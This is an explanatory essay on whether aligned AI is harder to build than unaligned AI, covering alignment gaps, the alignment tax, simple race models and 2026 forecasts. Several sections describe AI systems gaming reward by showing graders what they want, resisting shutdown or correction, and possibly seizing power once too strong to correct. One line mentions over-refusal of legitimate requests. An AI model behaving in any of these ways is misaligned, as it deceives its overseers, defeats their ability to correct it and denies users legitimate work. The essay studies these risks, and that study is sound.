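# Is aligned AI harder to build than unaligned AI, and would smarter humans make AI safer?

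## The questions and where they come from

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act on the values or intentions of the people they serve. Much of its strategy depends on timing. If engineers learn to build a very capable AI before they learn to make one safe, the years in between are dangerous, and anything that moves either date changes the danger.

Researchers have asked three questions about those dates since around 2010. Is an AI that reliably acts on human values harder to build than one that does not? Could an approach that needs little understanding of intelligence, such as copying a human brain into a computer, succeed before AI that engineers design or train? If people became more intelligent, would there be more or less time to make AI safe?

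### The terms

General AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Such a system could draft a contract, find the fault in a power company's billing software and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as someone who does it for a living. Many writers say "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify.

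An aligned AI is a general AI that reliably acts on the human values or intentions its makers meant it to serve. Texts from before about 2015 call this "Friendly AI". If told to raise a hospital's survival rate, an aligned AI would look for better treatments. An unaligned AI is a general AI whose makers did not ensure this reliability, whether or not they tried. Given the same instruction, it might turn away the sickest patients or alter the records, since either would raise the reported rate. An unaligned AI need not be hostile and might behave well for years, but nobody would have good reason to rely on it.

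A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. If technicians scanned a dead mathematician's preserved brain and ran the model, it should recognise her husband and be able to continue her unfinished proof. Older texts call this "uploading". The makers of an emulation might not need to know how thinking works, just as a clerk can photocopy a page of Greek without being able to read it. Brain-inspired AI, often called "neuromorphic AI", uses some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any particular person's brain.

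Human intelligence augmentation is any method of giving living or future people greater cognitive ability than they would otherwise have. In embryo selection, for example, parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos with the help of genetic scores that partly predict test performance.

### Why the order of arrival matters

Whichever of these technologies comes first affects how the others develop. Emulated people would be software, so their owners could copy them and, given enough hardware, run them faster than a living brain. A thousand copies of a good alignment researcher might finish decades of work in a few years, but copies of a good AI engineer might speed up work on unaligned AI just as much. Augmented people would pose the same problem more slowly. If a powerful unaligned AI came first, people might never get to choose what came next.

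An example with invented dates shows how the questions are connected. Suppose that someone could build general AI of some kind in 2035, but nobody could build aligned AI until 2045. Those ten years are the alignment gap. Emulations that arrived in 2030 could start working on alignment before the gap opened. Emulations that arrived in 2040 would come five years into it, when some company or government would very likely have already built unaligned AI. If the gap were only a few weeks long, neither emulations nor smarter humans would do much to make AI safer.

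The dates also affect one another. The neuroscience behind emulation could give engineers enough to build brain-inspired AI before anyone had emulated a whole person, which would move the 2035 date earlier. Smarter researchers speed up whatever they work on, whether or not it is safety. So deciding whether to fund brain scanning or embryo selection requires a view on how hard aligned AI is to build, and "hard" needs a more careful definition than these dates give it.

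### From Good to Muehlhauser

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He mentioned this condition only briefly, but most of the later literature is about whether anyone can meet it.

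Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) discussed whether aligned AI is harder to build than unaligned AI at length in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press). The chapter treats AI both as a danger and as a possible help against other dangers. It distinguishes technical failure, in which the AI does not do what its builders intended, from philosophical failure, in which it does but they intended the wrong thing. Building an aligned AI requires avoiding both failures, while building an unaligned one does not, which is part of the case that aligned AI is harder to build.

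In 2011, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, posted the essay "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" on the web forum LessWrong. Dai asked whether people who want a good outcome should try to build aligned AI directly or first pursue brain emulation or smarter humans. Dai thought the answer depended heavily on how hard aligned AI is to build and how likely its builders are to produce unaligned AI by accident. Dai leaned toward smarter humans first, partly because he suspected that building unaligned AI would take less intelligence than building aligned AI.

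A year later Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), collected the open problems of AI strategy in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He listed 25 questions without answering them. One is "How hard is it to create Friendly AI?" He also asked whether there is a safe way to make uploads, "where they don't turn into neuromorphic AI", and whether to push for brain emulation at all. Other questions are how much neuroscience contributes to AI rather than to emulation, and how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI could go slowly. Muehlhauser also asked which problems people must solve themselves and which they can leave to an AI, which has since become a practical question.

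None of these four writers knew what kind of AI would be built. The systems of 2026 developed from large neural networks, which engineers train on vast amounts of data and whose inner workings they only partly understand. This is partway to what the older texts called brute force, which means reaching general intelligence through computing power, data, search or copying, with little understanding of how intelligence works.

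### Where general AI stands in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It rates a task by how long the task takes a skilled person. For most tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form the curve is

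$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing it, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A demand for 80% success gives $t = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which for $\beta = 1$ is only a quarter of $h$. Headlines usually quote the 50% figure.

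In March 2025 that figure was about an hour. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and the updated plot still shows exponential growth in some abilities.

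A long horizon on these tasks does not amount to general AI. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The human times are those of a new hire or freelancer, who lacks a regular employee's background. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole.

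METR found the same weakness in tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too. On test design, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Alignment research probably has more in common with these tasks than with debugging. If so, AI may be able to speed up AI development well before it can speed up safety work.

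There is dispute over how well the measured horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may arise because Naam estimated the horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's direct measurements, but the gap seems too large for that to explain all of it.

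Naam said little about Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, but the most striking evidence on the other side comes from there. METR examined the company from the inside and estimated that it was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders can hardly check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

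That estimate has already changed forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had built a forecasting model whose most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their largest piece of evidence was the METR assessment, so the forecast depends heavily on findings that few people can inspect.

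### When forecasters expect general AI

Other forecasts run from "already here" to the second half of the century, partly because people disagree about progress and partly because they mean different things by AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

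Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories. In the interview behind The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. General AI as defined above lies somewhere between the two, so the early 2030s would be a fair guess based on these numbers.

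The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May 2026, gave much later dates for a much broader milestone. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, said 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, half of the 80%.

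These dates may be too late. The same panel predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be between three and four hours, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. METR reported one of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and the advances they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. However, an 18-month record is weaker evidence about 2050 than about 2028, and a system that beats strong professionals in every office occupation could arrive well after one that does what most people can.

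Whether the slower technologies could help depends on which of these dates is right. If parents select an embryo in December 2026, their child will be a few months old at the end of 2027 and about 23 in 2050.

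## What it means for aligned AI to be harder to build

The simplest argument that aligned AI is harder to build is that every aligned AI is a general AI, so nobody can build an aligned AI before somebody can build a general AI of some kind.

This argument proves only that aligned AI is no easier to build than unaligned AI. It holds whether the alignment gap, the time between the two dates, is zero or fifty years. The gap would be zero if the method that first produced general AI also happened to make it reliable.

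The argument also compares aligned AI with general AI of any kind, aligned or unaligned. To show that aligned AI is no easier to build than unaligned AI, it must also assume that a team able to build an aligned AI could skip the safety work and still have a working general AI. That assumption usually holds in engineering. For example, a car still drives if its makers skip the crash tests. The assumption could fail for AI if some of the safety work is also needed to make the system usable, and something like this happened with the first chatbots.

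### Five senses of "harder"

Aligned AI could be harder to build in the sense that it takes more total work, meaning more person-years of research and more computing power. This is almost certainly true, since a team that wants an aligned AI has to build a general AI and very probably do at least a little more. It is also a weak claim, because a project with enough money can pay for a lot of work.

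Money helps less if the extra work is serial, meaning its steps must follow one another, because adding people shortens such work only a little. People can divide parallel work among themselves. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates the difference with two imaginary research teams that do the same work. The second copy of a paper or blueprint adds almost nothing, so extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

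More serial work does not require more total work. If a project has $S$ years of serial work and $P$ person-years of parallel work, $n$ researchers need roughly

$$T = S + \frac{P}{n}$$

years. Suppose that building general AI takes 10,000 person-years, all parallel, and that aligning it takes 500 parallel person-years plus a chain of 20 steps that each take a year. With 1,000 researchers on each job, general AI takes 10 years and alignment takes 20.5, although alignment is about a twentieth of the work. With 10,000 researchers on each, general AI takes one year and alignment still takes 20. The extra staff have made the gap longer.

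"Harder" can also mean requiring more understanding or talent, and Dai suspected that aligned AI is harder in this sense. He argued in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* that there must be a level of intelligence below which people have a negligible chance of building aligned AI. Yudkowsky had already described how the level needed for unaligned AI could be low. Natural selection produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding, and researchers might similarly keep adding algorithms that work until the result is intelligent, without deeply understanding how the parts combine.

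Vladimir Nesov, another member of the forum, objected to Dai that inventors use knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, as when humans invented windmills and later space shuttles. Dai replied that a less intelligent population might reach windmills by trial and error and then stagnate, because shuttles need higher mathematics. Nesov thought such a population would eventually build shuttles if it stumbled on scientific institutions and its civilisation lasted, though he agreed that aligned AI would take longer than unaligned AI, all else equal. Nesov's view implies that people of ordinary ability need more time to build aligned AI, while Dai's implies that more time may not be enough unless people also become smarter.

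Aligned AI could also be harder to build in the sense that the first serious attempt is less likely to succeed. Two projects could cost the same and take equally long, yet one might have a 90% chance of working the first time and the other 20%. For most software, that difference means a few more months of repairs. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that nothing about alignment is impossible in principle, but he worries that a failed first attempt with a powerful enough system would leave nobody to make a second.

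Finally, each aligned system could cost more to build or run, even after everyone knows how to build one. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line, according to Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017). Engineers know how to write code that way, but most companies do not want to pay for it.

*Aligning adds time* is also a rare attempt to put a number on the gap. Yudkowsky imagines two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about AI capabilities. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He claims that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. This is a modest claim. It would hold if the careful project took twelve years and the reckless one ten, or if they took eighteen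 months and one year. He adds that alignment could be "easy in theory" and still take that much longer, because of extra testing, slower approval and shortcuts that the careful team must refuse.

The 25% matters as much as the two years. A project that wanted a 90% chance of success would presumably need longer, so the gap depends on how much risk people will accept.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making an AI system aligned. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided it into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes.

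A performance tax means the aligned system does worse at something than an unaligned version would. Leike measures it by how much extra computing power the aligned system needs to catch up. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but a reader of Leike's post pointed out that it should be 30%. The system uses $4 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9 = 1.3$ times the computing power it would need to write one answer per task.

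Development taxes are what a system's makers spend on aligning it, in researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate its answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a more expensive model.

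The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. The delay was about nine months for OpenAI's GPT-3, and by late 2022 the company could keep it within three months by reusing data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from this decrease, because the same methods will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to check, and then the delay could grow again.

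A performance tax can be zero or negative. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two scores,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the result on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model afterwards. If the score goes up, the tax is negative. This happened with InstructGPT on the measure that customers cared about. GPT-3 merely continued whatever text it received, so a user who typed a question might get back a list of similar questions. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 got worked examples to imitate. The instruction training was worth more to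 them than making the model over a hundred times larger.

That result shows why companies now do some alignment work without being forced to, but it covers only the part that customers notice. Customers notice unhelpful answers immediately, but they would not notice that a model would behave badly in one situation in a million, so companies have much less commercial reason to pay for that kind of reliability. Leike also noted that the comparison left out the drawback of refusing legitimate requests.

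The acceptable size of the tax depends on what the system is for. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a rival. For an AI that does alignment research inside a laboratory, he thought a system ten or even a hundred times as expensive to run could be acceptable. If alignment work would otherwise take 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax raises that to 11%. *Alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways to deal with the tax. People can find ways to pay it, for instance by agreeing that every company will, or lower it by developing kinds of AI that are easier to align.

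The tax and the gap are different quantities. If the gap were zero and the tax were 50%, anyone could build an aligned AI, but most companies might still choose not to. The tax could also be tiny once somebody found the right method, but finding it could take thirty years.

### A small model of the race

Yudkowsky described the outcome as a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI in the 2013 essay *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. A commenter restated this as a need to finish enough work on Friendly AI before anyone finishes enough work on AI.

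A few symbols make this more exact. Suppose that general AI needs an amount of work $C$, which researchers do at a rate $c$ per year. Alignment needs further work $A$, which they do at a rate $a$. Once general AI is possible, society can delay deploying it for $D$ years. Alignment is ready in time if

$$\frac{A}{a} \le \frac{C}{c} + D$$

The alignment gap is $A/a - C/c$ when that is positive. Otherwise it is zero, because alignment methods finished early can't be used until a general AI exists.

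Let $C = 20$, $A = 30$ and both rates be 1. With no delay, general AI arrives in 20 years and alignment in 30, so alignment is 10 years late. A large enough change in any one term would close the gap.

| Term | Starting value | Value that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment work, $A$ | 30 | 20 |
| Rate of alignment work, $a$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| General AI work, $C$ | 20 | 30 |
| Rate of general AI work, $c$ | 1 | 0.67 |
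| Delay, $D$ | 0 | 10 |

Several smaller changes could together close the gap. If alignment work went 20% faster, it would take 25 years, and if AI work went 10% slower, it would take about 22. Delaying AI by about three years would then cover the difference.

A long gap doesn't necessarily mean that alignment is hard. Suppose $A$ is only 10, half of $C$, but so few people work on alignment that $a$ is one third. Alignment still takes 30 years and is still 10 years late, this time because of neglect. If $a$ were 1, the gap would be zero, because one group would finish the alignment work while another was still building the AI. Aligned AI would still take 50% more total work than general AI alone.

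Speeding up both kinds of work equally shrinks the gap between them, but without a delay, alignment still comes too late, however large the speed-up. If both rates double, general AI takes 10 years and alignment 15, so the shortfall drops from 10 years to five, and a five-year delay is just enough for alignment to arrive in time. This matters because smarter researchers would probably speed up both.

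A general slowdown ought to do the opposite, but in a 2013 essay Yudkowsky favoured slower economic growth. He wrote that he would rather unfriendly AI were due in 2055 than in 2035. One reader objected that slowing everything down merely postpones the result. In the model, the reader is right if both rates fall by the same proportion, since halving them doubles the shortfall to 20 years. But Yudkowsky thought that alignment was more serial than AI development, so money and hardware would speed it up less. If a slump cut the rate of AI development, $c$, by a third and left the rate of alignment work, $a$, unchanged, the shortfall would disappear. His conclusion therefore depends on a *differential* speed-up or slowdown, one that affects one line of work more than the other.

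The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a far more detailed model that contains the same inequality. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed that takes 18 months, which corresponds to $C/c$. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so $D$ is 12 months. Gan measures safety work in halvings of the monthly chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The final system needs about 5.8 halvings to get below a risk limit of roughly 1% a month. If a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. So $A/a$ is about 17 months, which is less than the 30 months available from $C/c$ and $D$ together.

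But the laboratory needs the same chips for safety research and AI development, so raising $a$ lowers $c$. Gan's solution is to do safety research first and develop the AI afterwards. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts development a year late, it can keep the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. The estimated risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. However, nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and if the true productivity is half that, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

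Delay also carries risks that $D$ does not include. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that an extra year of alignment research might reduce the risk from AI by about 1%. During that year, people would face other threats to civilisation without an aligned AI to help, so the delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1% to those other risks.

### Where the model is too simple

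The model treats alignment and AI development as separate, but some work counts towards both $A$ and $C$. For example, the training that made InstructGPT follow instructions also made it a better product. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), poor alignment could also slow AI development, because unsafe or uncontrollable systems may be of little use for automated research. In that case, finishing $C$ would require doing part of $A$, and the gap would be shorter than the simple sum gives.

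Sharing can also make the gap longer. Someone in the discussion under Dai's essay suggested that people working on Friendly AI should avoid "dual use" topics, which help with unfriendly AI just as much. On this view, metaethics looked safe, but decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, looked less so.

Some alignment work may also have to wait until researchers have nearly general systems to study. Suppose that 6 of the 30 units of alignment work cannot start until two years before general AI. Even if researchers finish the other 24 early, those 6 take six years at a rate of 1 unit a year, so alignment is finished four years after general AI. To finish on time, researchers would have to triple that rate for the last two years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that the faster companies develop AI, the less time researchers have with systems at each level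 of capability, and so the less safety progress they can expect to make before the next level arrives.

Near-general systems could also do alignment research themselves. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of work in a short time, and that AI is the obvious source of labour. Using AI this way would raise $a$ sharply near the end, and probably $c$ too. Because the model holds these rates constant, it can't show which would rise first.

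The largest simplification is to treat $A$ as a single number, as if alignment were either solved or unsolved. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, point out that humanity could survive alongside powerful AI that was indifferent to it and had no goal that gave it a reason to destroy people. They doubt that this would be easy or would last, since a company whose AI ignored people would build another that it could use. Still, indifference is a much lower standard than reliably serving human values. The work required also depends on how capable the AI is. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith says that people can solve the problem without being confident that their methods would work on the most intelligent AI that physics allows.

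Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* replaces the single race with a comparison of two levels that change over time. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range. This describes the 2020s better than a single race does, because companies release a new system every few months and whether each one is safe is a separate question. The race model is still useful for studying a single step, such as the first general AI, if people first specify how safe that system has to be.

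### Aligned with whom?

An AI can be aligned with one user's intentions or with human values at large. Suppose a landlord asks an AI to find a legal pretext for evicting a tenant whose child is ill. An AI aligned with the landlord's intentions would find one, while one aligned with human values might refuse or suggest a way for the tenant to catch up on the rent.

Building an AI that follows one user's intentions is probably easier than building one that serves everyone, because the makers do not have to settle what humanity values and the user can correct misunderstandings as they arise. But the argument about bridges does not apply here, because neither kind of alignment includes the other. An AI that serves everyone must sometimes disobey its user, and a perfectly obedient AI will do what its user wants even if it harms others. The position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical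 Priorities* (2026) argues that work that promotes alignment in one sense can be counterproductive in another. For example, training an AI never to resist its operator would reassure people who worry about losing control of AI, but it would alarm people who worry about what the operator might do with it.

The gap may therefore be shorter for alignment with a user than for alignment with human values. If the first took 22 units of work and the second took 30, the gaps in the example above would be two years and 10 years. During the eight years between them, whoever controlled an obedient general AI could have it work on the remaining alignment problems or use it against their competitors. Cappelen and colleagues expect a good deal of use against competitors, because companies want AI workers that promote their success and companies are already in conflict with one another.

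## Arguments that aligned AI is much harder

The alignment gap could be a few weeks or several decades. Five arguments suggest that it is long, most of them from Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each gives a different reason why the work that makes an AI capable would not also make it safe, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

### A small target

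The oldest argument has three premises: an AI can be very intelligent whatever its final goal is; most final goals would be bad for people if a powerful AI pursued them; and human values are so complex that a goal missing one part of them can also end badly. If all this is true, only a small fraction of possible goals are acceptable. A team that wants an aligned AI has to give it one of these goals, while a team that only wants a capable AI does not.

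The "orthogonality thesis" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends it, with some caveats, and adds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, which is why so many goals would be bad for people. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both achieve more with more electricity, and more still if nobody could switch them off.

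As for complexity, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, and that their makers should then build this recogniser in as the machines' basic value. Yudkowsky replied in a 2008 chapter on AI risk that a superintelligent machine might satisfy the recogniser by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

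The AI researcher Richard Loosemore found it incoherent to suppose that an AI could be dangerous because it misunderstood its instructions. He argued that a machine so confused that it took "maximise human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about everything else too, and therefore harmless. The usual reply is that such a machine would understand what people meant but would not care, much as a confidence trickster understands what his victims want and uses that understanding to rob them.

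On this view, developers have to choose an AI's goals before it is intelligent enough to understand them, and becoming more intelligent later gives it no reason to adopt better ones. Telling it to adopt human values once it understands them may not solve the problem, because developers would have to express that instruction in terms the immature system could follow, and their description of "human values" might be slightly wrong. A superintelligence could explain how to write the instruction properly, but developers would need that explanation before they started building one.

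In this reply, programmers write a goal into a machine that doesn't yet understand anything. Companies now first train a language model on human writing, from which it learns what people mean by kindness or theft, and only then train it to behave well, so they have an existing idea of kindness to work with. But this later training rewards behaviour, and a model that understands its graders can earn the reward either by caring about what they care about or by working out what they would like to see. Both may produce the same behaviour.

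Human values may be simpler than the argument suggests. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* notes that one description of them fits in the human genome, which it puts at about four gigabytes. The genome actually takes up less than one gigabyte, since it has three billion letters at two bits each. However, knowing that a short description exists is little help to people who can't read it. The genome also needs a body, a childhood and a society to produce a person's values.

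A safe AI may not need human values. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that performed one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting even that far. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives won't necessarily cause a disaster. For instance, it might refuse to seize power for reasons no human would share. But Carlsmith concedes that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in a new situation.

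Complexity has therefore become less central to the case. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), wrote that aiming a general AI at anything looks harder than deciding where to aim it. The difficulty of aiming needs its own argument, because a small target is not necessarily hard to hit. Most ways of bolting together a million aircraft parts would produce something that can't fly, but engineers can build aircraft that fly because they know what the parts do and can test the result. The other arguments give reasons why AI might be different.

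### Computing power in place of understanding

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 chapter that as hardware improves, researchers need to understand less to build general AI. In the extreme case, natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why more computing power would help to make an AI friendly. If it doesn't, better hardware brings general AI closer without making aligned AI any easier to build.

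Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that researchers gain one unit of understanding a year, and that with today's hardware general AI would need 40 units and aligned AI 45. Each year's hardware progress lowers the first requirement by $k$ units and the second by $m$. The years until each becomes possible are

$$t_{\text{general}} = \frac{40}{1+k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{45}{1+m}$$

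If hardware stopped improving, the gap would be five years. The table shows the case where $k$ is 1, so general AI arrives in 20 years.

| Help that hardware gives alignment, $m$ | Years to aligned AI | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 years |
| 1 | 22.5 | 2.5 years |

The argument therefore requires only that computing power be much less useful for alignment than for building general AI, not that it be useless.

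Some alignment methods clearly improve with computing power. For example, a company can have one model write several answers and a second model pick the best. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of containing a fault that the second model can detect, the chance that four answers all contain such a fault is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Larger models also tend to be better at interpreting vague instructions and finding mistakes in long pieces of work.

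But suppose that another 1% of answers have faults that the second model can't detect. Whether the first model writes four answers or four thousand, about 1% of the chosen answers will still have these faults. The share could rise, because choosing from thousands of answers favours any that the second model overrates. A more capable second model might catch more of the faults, but people would need some reason to trust it.

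Computing power does help align systems that learn by training, so the claim that it gives no obvious help is too strong for them. It helps most with faults that people or their tools can already recognise. Better hardware could shorten the gap between unaligned and aligned AI if those are most of the faults that matter, but Yudkowsky's argument still largely holds if the dangerous ones are hidden.

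### One attempt

Alignment failures can be much harder to notice than failures of ability. If an AI fails to repair a billing program, the bills are still wrong, and its makers can try again. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky retells a possibly apocryphal story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. After training on 100 photographs, the network classified another 100 perfectly, but it then failed the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

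Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a fault that appears only once an AI is too powerful for anyone to correct. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people must align an AI before it can kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment must still hold afterwards. Nobody can safely test it under those later conditions. Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt in a new environment, as they have with some space probes, but they rely on strong theories, which AI researchers lack.

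In their example, you are thinking of making a colleague called Bob dictator of your country. You could first give Bob mock power over a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out. Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on Cold Takes. Lear had to decide how much power to give his daughters after seeing how they behaved while he was king.

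One way around this would be to trick an AI into believing it could take over, then see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI gullible enough to fall for the trick is not the AI people need to know about. Being told you have a weapon is also different from having built one and knowing how it works. Researchers might instead try to read the AI's thoughts and predict what it would do with real power, but that would depend on a theory of how its mind works, which nobody could have tested on the more powerful mind that came later.

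Ordinary statistics has the same limit. If an AI passes all of 1,000 independent tests, then by a rule of thumb, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 0.3%. But this bound applies only to situations like those in the tests.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks people will have more than one chance to align AI. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he argues that AI improves continuously and that people can learn about risks and remedies from the systems they already have. He also argues that society becomes more powerful along with AI, because people can use it for defence and for research on controlling AI. He objects that no evidence could change the minds of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, if everything before the critical moment is irrelevant.

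Yudkowsky and Soares answer this sort of complaint with a comparison to Newton's mechanics. It made superb predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send a parcel to a distant star at close to the speed of light would have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The comparison shows that a great deal of good evidence can mislead people about new conditions, but not that AI will be such a case. Newton's mechanics also worked for many things that Newton never saw.

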